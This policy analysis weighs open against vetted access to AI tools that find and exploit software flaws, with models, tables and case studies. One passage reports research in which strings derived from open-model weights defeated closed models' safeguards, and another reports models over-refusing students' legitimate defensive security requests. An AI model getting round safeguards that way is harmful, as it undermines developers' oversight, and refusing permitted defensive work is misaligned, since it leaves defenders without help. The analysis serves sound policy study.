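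The third step in the argument compares unrestricted access only with a world in which nobody has the technology. A puzzle from Frances Kamm shows why the choice of comparison matters. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand and watch. Avoiding the burns is a strong reason to stand and watch rather than save the child, but it is no reason to stand and watch rather than go to the café, because you avoid the burns either way. One explanation is that reasons are contrastive, meaning that the weight of a reason for an option can depend on which alternative the option is compared with.

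Preventing attacks is a strong reason to choose unrestricted access over secrecy, but a weaker reason to choose it over access for vetted users, who would prevent many of the same attacks. Defense-dominance favors unrestricted access over vetting only to the extent that vetting would shut out, delay or discourage useful defenders.

Advocates of openness can fairly ask whether the better policy is available. Philosophers discuss a related question with the story of Professor Procrastinate, who is the right person to review a book and has time to do it, but who will never finish the review if he accepts. His best option is to accept and write it, but the journal will get nothing if he accepts, which seems a good reason to decline. Similarly, a government might be able to run a fast and fair vetting program, though everyone who knows the agency in charge expects two-year delays. Philosophers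 disagree about whether to judge the professor by what he could do or by what he will do. But someone outside the agency who has to choose between open access and vetting should compare open access with the program the agency is likely to run.

The premises about timing and the distribution of harm cover facts that a favorable total can hide. A gain over ten years does little for a company that goes bankrupt in the first year, and a technology may save millions of people money while exposing a few to a fatal attack.

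The argument needs its last premise because a developer only ever has an estimate of whether the technology favors defense. Ross similarly says of duty in general that when an act has features that count for and against it, we take a "moral risk" whatever we decide. Even an estimate that is probably right may not be enough to justify release. If a model has a 60 percent chance of preventing a net 10 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of causing a net 20, releasing it does 2 units of net harm on average. And the developer can't take back published weights if the less likely outcome occurs.

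### Rules, presumptions and the burden of proof

All of this could be correct and still be bad advice for officials. The encyclopedia's account of weighing concerns what makes an act right, which is separate from how people should decide. Ross had no general rule for ranking conflicting duties, and he compared the final judgment to judging the beauty of a poem. John Rawls complained that a theory of this sort is only "half a conception", because rational discussion stops once the weighing starts. An agency that has to weigh everything this way will often do it badly.

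Officials make mistakes about new technology, and companies lobby them. A company that sells vetted access to a model, for instance, gains from a rule that keeps free competitors off the market. Officials also tend to give too much weight to visible harms, because the public will blame them for an attack carried out with a tool they approved but will never hear of an attack that a forbidden tool would have prevented. A simple rule that opens access to every defense-dominant technology might therefore do better over many decisions than officials who consider each case separately, even though the rule is sometimes wrong.

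Whether a rule of opening every defense-dominant technology does better than officials deciding case by case depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that 90 of 100 such technologies should be open and 10 restricted. Officials who misjudge a fifth of each group wrongly restrict 18 and wrongly open 2. The rule wrongly opens 10 and makes no other mistakes, so it makes half as many errors. But if wrongly opening a technology does five times as much harm as wrongly restricting one, the officials' mistakes do 28 units of harm and the rule's do 50. With these error rates, the rule is better only if a wrongful release does less than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction. That is more plausible for a minor scanning tool than for the weights of a powerful model.

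Under the rule, officials must also decide whether a technology favors defense, which is one of the hardest judgments involved. The same agency that can't be trusted to compare access policies would have to make that judgment, under pressure from the same lobbyists. To reduce the room for error, a rule would have to depend on something easier to observe, such as whether attackers can already buy an equivalent tool.

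A strict rule would forbid officials to act on certain considerations, even good ones. Joseph Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. If you promise your partner to spend a bonus only with your daughter's interests in mind, your enjoyment of coffee is still a reason to buy an espresso machine, but you have promised not to act on it. Raz accepts that people who follow exclusionary reasons will sometimes act against the balance of the other reasons, and his critics regard this as a defect. A rule about access would be defective if it required officials to ignore clear evidence that a particular release would kill people.

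A presumption of openness is more flexible, because it keeps a technology open only until someone shows good reason to restrict it, and it excludes no evidence. It resembles prima facie evidence in common-law courts, which is enough to prove a point unless the other side rebuts it. Advocates of release would first have to show that a technology favors defense. Those who want to restrict it would then have to show why it should be restricted, for example because vetting would keep most of the defensive benefit, or because defenders in some field can't use the technology. If they succeed, the technology should be restricted. One can support this presumption and still expect it to be rebutted in many cases.

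A verdict for open access is a claim that it is the best policy, whereas a presumption may leave a technology open simply because neither side could prove its case. The difference matters for AI that finds software flaws, since specialists have not established whether it favors attackers or defenders, and the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Some people would presume openness for every technology because they think nobody should need permission to learn or build things. Advocates of restriction would then bear the burden from the start, and advocates of openness wouldn't have to show that the technology favors defense.

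It would be unfair to put the burden of proof on people who can't meet it. The developer of an unreleased model can test it thoroughly, while outside critics may never have used it. If the critics must prove that the model is dangerous, they need access for testing or at least the developer's results. But a volunteer who writes a small scanning tool can't pay for a study of its effects on society, so demanding proof of safety would amount to a ban. The standard of proof can also depend on how serious a mistake would be. Postponing the publication of a model's weights could reasonably require less evidence than closing a public service, which the developer could restrict later if problems appeared.

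### The same gap in the argument for restriction

A kitchen knife is more useful to an attacker than to the victim, yet shops sell knives to almost anyone because people need to cook. Benefits that have nothing to do with security can therefore also outweigh the reason that offense-dominance gives for restricting access.

The evidence for restricting a tool can also be weak. If a tool broke into every machine in a laboratory test, but the testers had switched off the machines' usual defenses, the result is poor evidence that the tool favors attackers in practice. Even when a tool does favor attackers, that is no reason to restrict it if restriction wouldn't keep it from them. When every serious criminal group already has a copy of a password-cracking program, a ban mainly takes it away from the people who test whether their own employees' passwords are safe. Advocates of restriction therefore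 have to show that their policy would reach attackers in time to matter and that no less restrictive policy would work as well. They also have to consider who would lose protection.

In their decision tree, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang require more than offense-dominance to reach a verdict on access, but they don't apply the same caution to defense-dominance.

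## When is open access better than access for vetted users only?

Defense-dominance favors open access over a world without the technology, but not necessarily over managed access. Under managed access, only vetted users get the technology, sometimes only for certain uses, and they are usually monitored. Vetting prevents some misuse but also loses some of the defensive benefit, so whether open access is better depends on how much misuse vetting prevents and how much benefit it loses.

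### The comparative condition

Let B be the harm that defenders prevent with a technology under open access, and H the harm that attackers do with it. Both are relative to a world where nobody has the technology or an equivalent. Open access then has a net benefit of B − H, and the technology is defense-dominant when B is greater than H.

Coverage, written c, is the share of the defensive benefit of open access that managed access still delivers. Leakage, written l, is the share of the misuse under open access that still happens under managed access, because attackers deceive the people who vet them, steal a copy or find an equivalent elsewhere. Running the scheme costs k, which includes the staff who check applicants and the time that honest applicants spend on forms. Managed access therefore yields cB − lH − k. It beats open access when

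cB − lH − k > B − H,

which rearranges to

(1 − l)H > (1 − c)B + k.

The left side is the misuse the scheme prevents, and the right side is the protection it loses plus its running cost. A large B makes the condition harder to meet, but the condition can hold even when B is much greater than H.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100, H is 40 and k is 5. The technology then prevents 2.5 times as much harm as it enables, and open access yields a net benefit of 60.

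| Coverage | Leakage | Open access yields | Managed access yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 60 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 60 | 39 |

The technology is the same in all three rows, but managed access is better only in the first, and fairly small changes in coverage or leakage would reverse that result. With leakage at 0.3, coverage has to exceed 0.77, and with coverage at 0.8, leakage has to stay below 0.375. Few people could estimate either number that precisely before a scheme starts.

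Defense-dominance is sometimes enough to justify open access. If H were 4 instead of 40, a perfect vetting scheme would prevent 4 units of harm and cost 5 to run, so open access would be better at any level of coverage. This is probably true of an ordinary password manager. Criminals can use one to guard their own accounts, but checking every customer's identity would bring little benefit.

The condition also applies to technologies that favor offense. If B is 40 and H is 100, open access yields −60. A vetting scheme with coverage of 0.8, leakage of 0.2 and a cost of 5 yields 7, which is better than not having the technology.

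Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, proposed a similar test for any measure that restricts an AI capability. They multiply two ratios. The first, H/B, is the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use. The second, which they call the Targetedness Ratio, is the percentage by which the restriction reduces misuse divided by the percentage by which it reduces legitimate use, or (1 − l)/(1 − c) in the notation above. If the product is greater than 1, the harm the restriction prevents exceeds the value it destroys. The products for the three rows of the table are 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2. When a technology favors defense, the first ratio is below 1, so vetting has to reduce misuse by a sufficiently larger percentage than legitimate use. In the example, the percentage reduction in misuse must be at least 2.5 times the percentage reduction in legitimate use.

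Their product leaves out the cost of running the scheme, which can determine whether vetting beats open access when the filter is weak. They mention an OpenAI classifier that recognized 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of other text. Suppose open access would bring 100 units of benefit and 40 units of harm. A vetting scheme with the classifier's rates would prevent 10.4 units of harm and lose 9 units of benefit, so it would pass their test with a net gain of 1.4 units. If it also had 5 units of running costs, it would do worse than open access.

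### Who has to have the tool

A scheme that admits very few people can still protect many, because a maintainer's repair protects everyone who installs it. According to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Mozilla reported 271 bugs that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had identified for a single version of Firefox. In this case, one organization's access protected a very large number of people who did not have access themselves.

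Giving the same model to thousands of outsiders might have added little. Pesoli and his coauthors argue that the scarce resource is now the time of maintainers, who must review and release each fix. They divide the cost of an accepted fix into generating candidate reports, confirming which are genuine, preparing a repair, and getting it through the maintainer's review. Suppose these stages cost $1,000 per fix, of which generating candidates accounts for $200. A model that generated candidates for free would save only a fifth, and less if it also produced more false reports for people to check. Language models can help with the other stages too, but Pesoli and his coauthors expect the number of reports on open-source software to grow much faster than maintainers' capacity to handle them.

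If maintainers are the bottleneck, giving access only to them may provide most of the defensive benefit. Pesoli and his coauthors don't draw this conclusion. They also defend open-weight models, arguing that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies to set prices, grant access and let them audit what they use.

Much defensive work has to be done separately at each organization. If a hospital misconfigures a database and exposes it to the internet, no software maker can correct that with an update. Someone has to examine each hospital's network. When protection depends on millions of organizations each running a tool on their own systems, limiting access to a few thousand users loses most of the benefit. Giving intermediaries access can recover some of it, because one security company may protect hundreds of smaller clients.

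Some legitimate users won't apply for vetted access even if they would pass the check, because a monitored service may record what they type, which can include customer data and descriptions of their own weak points. With open weights, a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines and send nothing to the developer.

Screening also blocks some legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to language models while defending live systems in a national cyber defense competition. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of them. If the refused requests were as valuable as the rest, coverage could be at most about 0.88, but the refusals fell heavily on important work. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to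 analyze malicious software.

Models refused students who said they had permission more often than the others, 21.8 percent of the time against 11.6 percent. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of help they wanted, but when the researchers removed the claims of permission from refused requests, the models accepted many more of them. An attacker can easily claim permission too, so a model that has only the conversation to go on has reason not to rely on such a claim. A program that verifies identity outside the conversation, as some developers' programs did in 2026, could avoid this particular mistake, but Campbell and his coauthors did not test one.

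Developers can also screen the request itself. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends weighing what a request would contribute to an attack against its defensive benefit and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. Screening works poorly when legitimate and harmful requests look alike. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personalized message to trick one victim. The text may closely resemble a marketing email, so a filter that blocks one will often block the other.

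### What attackers can use instead

Advocates of open release often argue that restricting access keeps little from attackers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) bases this argument on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. For example, an open model that only repeats biological facts found on Wikipedia adds little danger, even if the facts themselves are dangerous.

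Kapoor and his coauthors assess marginal risk by first naming the threat and who might carry it out, then asking how much of that harm already happens and which defenses exist. They then look for evidence that open models add to the harm, ask how easily new defenses could counter it, and state what remains uncertain. They applied this procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six studies had not shown that open models increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

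Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing open release with a more restricted release, as well as with a world without AI. They warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe, since users can get around a developer's safeguards. For a choice between open and managed access, the marginal risk of opening is (1 − l)H, the left side of the condition. The argument from marginal risk then amounts to a claim that leakage is high. With H at 40 and leakage at 0.9, for example, the marginal risk is only 4.

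In February 2024, researchers judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had fuzzers and other search tools, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Their analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not change the balance dramatically. Its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to models as capable as Mythos Preview.

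Their method doesn't always favor openness. They found considerable marginal risk for nonconsensual sexual images of real people. Users can adapt an open image model to a particular person's face, run it on a phone, and easily remove any safeguards.

Attackers often have substitutes for a restricted technology. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biological work. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading open models from other developers did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. If the test accurately measures how much a model would help an attacker, withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied little to an attacker who could download a rival open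 model.

Leakage also rises with time, even if nobody deceives the vetters, because openly available models catch up with restricted ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, but says it is unclear how much additional risk they create. An access scheme that works well in its first month may therefore have little effect on attackers a year later.

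Some substitutes aren't AI models. Pesoli and colleagues quote Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 20 percent of cases, by abusing passwords and other credentials in 22 percent and by phishing in 16 percent. A gang that can't get a model for finding flaws might buy stolen passwords instead. This substitution weakens the case for vetting, but it also reduces B, because repairing every flaw in a company's software prevents less harm if the gang then gets in with a stolen password.

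A substitute may also be much harder to use. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program and had a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours. They had built the program from public data and software, so restricting it wouldn't stop a capable chemist from building another. Anderljung and Hazell still favor restricting such programs, because fewer people could then do harm. Leakage depends on how many of the likely attackers can use the substitute, so it may be low even if the substitute is free.

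Comparing each release to what is already available can also understate the total harm. Suppose that ten developers publish models one after another and each adds 4 units of harm. Every release has low marginal risk compared with the one before, but together they add 40 units. Shevlane and Dafoe reply to researchers who expect someone else to publish that the field as a whole needs a policy it can defend, and the same reply applies here. A developer that can't influence the others may still be right that restricting its own model would achieve little.

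One developer's release can also weaken another's safeguards. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report that researchers used the weights of two open models to create strings of characters that defeated a model's safeguards when added to a request. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. How much leaks from a vetted-access scheme therefore depends partly on developers outside it.

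Comparing an open model with existing tools on the day of release can miss what happens afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it points out that users can weaken the model's safety protections by training it further, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains easy to manipulate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the harm without language models from past incidents, historical frequencies and expert judgment, and then estimates how much the models add. But past incidents are a poor guide if no earlier tool had the same abilities.

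Kapoor and his coauthors say that their framework cannot decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the added benefit or consider what is lost by not releasing it. The right side of the condition, (1 − c)B + k, supplies the missing part of that comparison. Low marginal risk favors open access only if the protection lost through vetting and the burden of administering it outweigh the small amount of harm vetting would prevent.

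Substitutes should be counted only once in the calculation. In the third row of the table, H is 40 and leakage is 0.9, so vetting prevents 4 units of harm. An analyst could instead measure H against a world in which the substitutes already exist, which would make H equal to 4. Applying the leakage of 0.9 again would then count the substitutes twice, giving 0.4 and understating the harm prevented by a factor of ten.

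### Where the simple model goes wrong

In the formula, defensive benefit and misuse are independent, but repairs by vetted maintainers also leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit. In the first row of the table, attackers who get around the scheme do 12 units of harm. If the repairs reduce that harm by a quarter, to 9, managed access yields 66.

Excluding defenders can have the opposite effect, because an attacker with a stolen copy of the tool will look for organizations that couldn't use it. If this raises the harm from 12 to 18, managed access yields 57, which is less than open access. Both effects may occur at once, and the formula doesn't show which is larger. The first might be larger in a scheme for browser makers, since their repairs reach nearly everyone. The second might be larger in a scheme that admits large banks and excludes small ones.

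The calculation also leaves out the benefits of open access other than defense. Kapoor and colleagues mention competition, outside scrutiny of the developer, scientific research that needs a model's weights, and adaptation to languages that a company has neglected. Suppose these benefits are worth 10 units under open access and a vetting scheme preserves half of that value. Open access then yields 70 units and managed access 68, so open access is better than the scheme in the first row. Security agencies may ignore these benefits because protecting them isn't part of their job.

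### Choosing how much to restrict

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers developers a way to choose between levels of access. The report objects that developers usually decide by looking at possible misuse, without systematically asking which defenders could use the capability safely. It proposes differential access, which means arranging access so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, and describes three approaches to it.

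| Approach | When it is suitable | Who gets access | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | The risk is low, or open models already have the same capabilities | Everyone, sometimes with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | The risk is moderate or fairly high | Different users at different levels, depending on trust and need | Administration that can delay honest users and favor large organizations |
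| Deny by Default | Misuse could have severe consequences for society | A few carefully chosen defenders, or only the developer and governments | Less innovation and many defenders left without the capability |

A developer first assesses how capable the model is. IAPS suggests a scale, based on the UK AI Security Institute's work, that runs from no cybersecurity skill at level 0 to the skill of a well-resourced state at level 6. If a model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should act on the 5. The developer then sets a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and chooses the defenders who can best achieve it.

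The defenders' maturity and criticality guide the choice. Maturity is an organization's ability to keep the tool secure and put it to use, and criticality is how much other people depend on the organization. Makers of major operating systems rank high on both and get priority. Many power and water companies are critical but not mature, so IAPS suggests working through the security companies that serve them. Independent security researchers are less critical individually, but they can find flaws in software that many others use.

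Choosing defenders this way raises coverage without admitting everyone. It can also reduce leakage, because a mature organization is less likely to let an intruder steal its password to the system. Such theft is a serious risk, since attackers can use a list of vetted users to choose their targets.

IAPS generally recommends tighter restrictions for more capable models, using capability as a stand-in for risk because risk is so hard to assess. The comparative condition doesn't support this as a general rule, since a more capable tool may also be more useful for defense. The scheme in the second row of the table prevents 28 units of misuse and loses 40 units of benefit. If a better model multiplies both B and H by ten, the same scheme prevents 280 and loses 400, so its net loss grows from 12 units to 120. The recommendation also has to assume either that harm grows faster than benefit as models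 improve or that leakage falls. Both are plausible for the most capable models. A model that gives a small criminal group the abilities of a state could do unusual damage, and attackers would have few substitutes for it. But IAPS doesn't demonstrate either assumption, and it acknowledges that developers can't justify or fine-tune restrictions without much more detailed study of particular threats.

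The report treats excessive restriction as an equal concern. If hostile governments develop or steal a capability that defenders lack, the result is what IAPS calls an offensive overhang, in which defenders become more and more vulnerable to tools they can't use themselves. With the same B, H and k, a scheme with coverage of 0.1 and leakage of 0.5 yields −15, which is worse than either open access or nobody having the technology.

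To reduce this danger, IAPS suggests that the owner of a very capable model could use it on defenders' behalf. The owner would simulate an attack by a hostile state and tell the defender the results, or notify software makers of flaws in their products. Defenders would benefit without using the model themselves, but they would have to let the owner into sensitive systems, and the organizations that most need the service may be unable to pay for it. If a government ran the service, software makers might also fear that its intelligence agencies would use the flaws instead of reporting them.

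Many security researchers would dislike limiting access to vetted users, because their field has long valued openness and independent researchers have made important discoveries. IAPS accepts that giving access only to large organizations could exclude these researchers, and it asks developers to explain how they choose whom to admit. It also notes that familiar measures, such as writing safer software and requiring two-factor authentication, may sometimes do more good than any AI tool.

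### Getting the benefits of openness another way

Seger and colleagues ask what people hope to gain from publishing a model, and whether a less risky option could achieve the same. They accept that open release has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far, but argue that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They add that society may later become resilient enough to make publication safe.

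Openness lets outsiders find problems in a model that its developer missed. A developer can get some of this benefit by inviting independent auditors or by paying members of the public who report faults. In an early trial of such payments, OpenAI offered $20,000 in credit for using its models and received more than 1,500 reports, though few revealed problems that its own testers had not already found. Seger and colleagues also suggest a service that would let trusted researchers modify and retrain a model more freely than ordinary customers can.

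Openness also lets people adapt a model to new purposes, and it spreads control over the technology beyond a few companies. Substitutes for it are less convincing here, because a company that lets outsiders build extensions for its model can still refuse a project or withdraw the model. Auditors the developer selects may also be reluctant to embarrass it, so Seger and colleagues want independent selection and rules that require developers to respond to auditors' findings.

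These proposals mostly concern research on AI models and their faults. A researcher studying why a model gives dangerous answers needs different access from a hospital looking for weaknesses in its network, so a scheme's success with auditors would not show that it reaches a large share of cyber defenders.

Another option is staged release, in which a developer offers successively more powerful versions through a service it controls and observes how people use each one before offering the next. Seger and colleagues take a repeated need to add safeguards as a clear sign that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, because users could remove those safeguards. Staged release also delays benefits to honest users, and the developer may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

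How vetted users receive a model also matters. A developer can let them use it through a service or send them the weights to run on their own machines, which Seger and colleagues call a gated download. A gated download suits organizations that can't share their data, but a single leak can turn it into open access. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone leaked the weights, and anyone on the internet could get them.

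## What if defenders gain the advantage only after a delay?

Meta restricted access to LLaMA's weights, but they leaked after about a week. Most restrictions last longer, but few keep an AI capability from attackers permanently, because other developers catch up. A restriction can still give defenders a head start, a period in which they have the capability and most attackers do not.

A head start matters because a technology can favor attack at first and defense in the long run. Suppose everyone gets a model that finds software flaws. For six months, attackers exploit flaws faster than maintainers repair them, causing a net 20 units of harm a month. By then most of the old flaws are gone, programmers use the model to check new code before they publish it, and the model prevents a net 10 units of harm a month. Open release breaks even after 18 months and is 1,020 units ahead after ten years,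 so the model is defense-dominant when judged by the ten-year total.

If vetted maintainers could repair the old flaws during those six months, while attackers lacked the model, the world could avoid most of the early loss of 120 units and still get the later gains on time. But this works only if the transition begins when maintainers get the model. If it begins when the public gets it, for instance because companies put off updating until attacks start, six months of restriction would only delay both the losses and the gains by six months.

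### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw endangers a computer until that computer runs the repaired code, and several groups of people have to act before that can happen.

| Step | Who has to act | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the report | Maintainers | False reports, duplicates, and reports that nobody can reproduce |
| Writing the repair | Maintainers | Finding a change that doesn't break other software |
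| Releasing it | Maintainers or the vendor | Testing, and waiting for a scheduled release date |
| Packaging it | Distributors, such as the makers of Linux systems | Building the new version for many different systems |
| Installing it | Every operator or user | Testing, restarts, and machines that can't stop working |

A model that finds flaws speeds up the work that comes before the first row of the table. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that "discovery alone does not protect users", so the program it announces pairs the company's models with security engineers who review the findings and help write the fixes.

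Attackers also learn something at each step. Before a fix is public, they have to discover the flaw themselves or steal knowledge of it. Afterward, they can locate it by comparing the old and new versions of the program. A fix therefore protects the people who install it and, for a while, endangers those who don't. In open-source projects, the danger can start before anyone can install the fix, because the fix appears in the public source code days or weeks before the next release.

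For a long time this mattered less than it might have, because few experts could work backward from a fix to an attack, and doing so took them a good deal of time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In 2020, the security company Mandiant examined 25 such flaws and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

### How fast a fix becomes an attack

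In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models remove this delay. For each of 18 security fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, they gave the models the code change and the program from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and could not see the confidential bug reports. An attack counted only if it succeeded on the old version and failed on the new one, which confirmed that it used the flaw in question.

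Mythos Preview built working attacks for 8 of the 18 fixes. It finished the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offered to the general public, built two with its safeguards switched off. The median wait between one of these fixes becoming public and the release of a Firefox version that included it was 19 days. Firefox is a good case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically.

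Windows should be harder, since Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, each of which lets someone with a limited account take full control of the machine. Starting from the published fix, Mythos Preview gained full control in 8 of the 21 cases, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 per attack. No other model completed an attack. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could at least trigger 13 of those.

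Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight attacks before an ordinary update reached any of a customer's devices through Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations. Autopatch typically needs seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of those devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

These tests cover one step of an attack. An intruder still has to find targets, deliver the attack and escape detection, and the Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview also failed on more than half of the fixes in each set, so a published fix does not yet reliably lead to a working attack. Still, the expert labor needed to turn a fix into an attack used to protect slow updaters, and it is now cheap for anyone with access to such a model. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*,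 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give this skill at building attacks as one of the main reasons Anthropic began with Project Glasswing instead of a general release.

Restricting a model like this therefore protects people by denying attackers help in finding unknown flaws and in exploiting flaws that defenders have just fixed. The second kind of protection matters more as vetted defenders publish more fixes.

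### What a head start is worth

Suppose a new model reveals 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and count a flaw as repaired only when the systems that need the fix have installed it. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, the flaws have a half-life of two months. With a half-life of h months, the number left after t months is

1,000 × 2^(−t/h).

| Head start | Flaws left, half-life of 2 months | Flaws left, half-life of 12 months |
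|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 841 | 972 |
| Four months | 250 | 794 |
| Six months | 125 | 707 |
| Ten months | 31 | 561 |

A four-month restriction removes three quarters of what attackers could have used if repairs are fast, but even a ten-month restriction leaves more than half of it if repairs are slow. Halving repair time can help defenders more than doubling the length of the restriction would.

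The table assumes that repairs go equally fast whoever has the model. Advocates of openness would object that open access speeds up repairs, because every hospital and small company can then search its own systems. If open access cut the half-life of the flaws from twelve months to six, publishing the model at once would give attackers about 8,660 flaw-months in total, where a flaw-month is one flaw that attackers can find for one month. If the developer instead restricted the model for four months and then published it, attackers would get about 6,870 flaw-months from the 794 remaining flaws, plus any from leaks during the restriction. Without leaks, the restriction would prevent about 1,790 flaw-months, even though repairs would go only half as fast while it lasted.

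If half of the misuse leaks through, the benefit of restriction disappears. In this simple model, the break-even leakage is the half-life under open access divided by the half-life under restriction, here six divided by twelve, however long the restriction lasts. Open access may not speed up repairs to a web browser, because the maker writes them and delivers them through updates. The ratio is then close to 1, and a restriction helps if it keeps out even a modest share of attackers. If open access would make repairs ten times faster, leakage would have to stay below a tenth for restriction to help. The model treats every flaw-month as equally harmful, which overstates the benefit of restriction if attackers who get early access go straight for the most valuable targets.

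### How long restriction can last

Attackers who can't get a restricted model can wait for an open one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates how long they would have to wait. AISI tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

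At that rate, open models would match Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between August and November. AISI warns against this extrapolation because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, and earlier lags don't show how soon others can repeat it. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

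Test results for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggest that the lag depends on the skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent of Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. On a test of building attacks, it scored 54.4 percent, far below Mythos 5's 78 percent. If independent tests confirm this, open models had caught up at finding flaws, the skill maintainers need most, while restriction was still denying attackers the more dangerous skill of building attacks.

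Z.ai also announced that it would delay releasing its model's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Two weeks is a short time for repairs. At the median wait in Anthropic's study, a maintainer who fixed a Firefox flaw on the first day of the delay would have shipped the new version five days after the weights came out. The delay may have helped with the worst few flaws, and it gave Z.ai time to test the model. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the weights after publication.

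Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offered a general explanation of such lags in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. More groups can then afford that level (the access effect), and every group gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every year. After three years, a group with $12.5 million can train an equally capable model. But by then a developer that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $800 million at the start, so it is still ahead.

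Large developers will tend to encounter a dangerous capability first, so they can warn others and build defenses before it spreads. But their lead protects people only where a better model can counter an older one. For example, a better model may find a software flaw before attackers do, but it can't restart a hospital's servers after an attack.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that as costs fall, permanently keeping a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls. She would use the interval to prepare society for when the capability is common. On this view, a developer who restricts a model should be able to say what it expects defenders to have finished by the time equivalent models appear.

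Defenders may need more time than the lag AISI measured. The day after PHP's developers repaired two critical flaws in October 2026, Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X that things would get much worse before they got better and that "we need to hold on for ~18 months". If he is right, the transition will last about three times as long as that lag, and defenders will need a new head start with each generation of models. However, he gave no argument for his figure. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi who discusses the post, points out that AI companies can profit from selling tools for both attack and defense.

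### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used on the servers of about 70 percent of websites. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed signs of a memory-handling bug. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), nobody then knew how to exploit the bug, each proposed fix risked breaking something else, and the maintainers could not agree on one.

On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported that an outsider could use the mistake to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, Google's security company Wiz reported another route on August 24, and OpenAI found a further one in September. As Sundararajan notes, these discoveries were less independent than they look, because Calif was using OpenAI's models. The maintainers then made the repair their first priority. They arranged an embargo, under which everyone who knew of the flaws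 would keep quiet until the fix came out on October 22, and gave distributors the fix early so they could prepare.

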